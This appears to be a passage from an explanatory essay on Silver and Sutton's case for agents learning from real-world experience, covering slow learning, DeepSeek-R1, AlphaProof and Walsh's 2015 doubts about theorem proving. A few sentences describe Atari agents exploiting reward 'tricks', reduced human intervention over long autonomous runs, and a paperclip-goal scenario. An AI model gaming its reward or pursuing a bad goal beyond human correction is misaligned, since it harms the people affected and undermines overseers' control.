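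In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton admit that agents trained in games "did not leap the gap" to reality, where problems are open-ended and rewards are hard to define. Human data provided the missing breadth, but they argue that the ability to discover things people do not know was lost. AlphaZero had that ability, and it found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. A system that only imitates people inherits their mistakes. One trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics in terms of spirits.

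Their remedy is for agents to learn continuously from the results of their actions in the world. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure those results instead of relying on an expert's opinion of an action before anyone has tried it. A cooking assistant, for example, would learn from whether people enjoyed a cake made from its recipe. The user would set the goal, and a network would choose which measurements count toward it, such as heart rate and sleep for someone who wants to get fitter.

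According to *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has since acted on this view by leaving DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about $1 billion in its first round. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that Sutton has made the same point with a video of a baby exploring its toys. He argued that babies, unlike language models, can create new knowledge from experience.

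In *Entry #3* of a personal blog, Gerard Sans accused Silver and Sutton of dismissing serious technical difficulties and risking a misleading picture of AI progress.

The strongest recent examples learned from both human data and experience. AlphaProof began with human proofs, and DeepSeek-R1 began as a language model. They support the claim that experience can take a system beyond its human data, but not that it can replace that data. DreamerV3 comes much closer to learning from experience alone, but it cannot do language tasks such as summarizing a legal document.

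Learning from the real world is also slow. DQN made 50 million decisions while learning each game, and a health assistant that made one recommendation a day would need about 137,000 years to make as many. It could learn from many users at once and use a world model to learn more from each result, but it would still have to wait for the effects on users' health to appear. Silver and Sutton acknowledge the delay and suggest that it might slow AI that improves itself.

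Rewards from the world can go wrong too. Silver and Sutton accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods. They argue that a reward can change when people show concern, so an agent told to make paperclips would be corrected before it used up the Earth's resources. Fresh human judgments largely fixed the Atari agents' tricks, but people might not notice the effects of a bad health or business goal for years.

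### Walsh's doubt about theorems

In February 2015, Toby Walsh wrote in The Conversation that deep learning seemed good at things people do without much thought, such as recognizing a cat or playing an arcade game. He thought it was "much less clear" that it would be as good at high-level reasoning, such as proving difficult mathematical theorems. He expected a backlash against deep learning within a few years.

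Deep learning systems have since proved major open conjectures. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, solved an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a related conjecture, praised the proof as exceptionally elegant.

Walsh was therefore wrong about deep learning, but his doubt was reasonable for DQN. A network that starts with random weights and learns from a score would almost never find a proof, so it would have nothing to learn from. The systems that succeeded had first learned from human writing, including mathematics. Walsh also called deep learning one piece of a jigsaw that researchers would have to combine with others, and AlphaProof, which combines a network, human proofs and a proof checker, fits that description well.

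However, he had the order of difficulty backwards for general models. GPT-5.4 Pro could solve the Erdős problem, but in *AtariBench*, GPT-5.4 lost track of a car in the road-crossing game Freeway.
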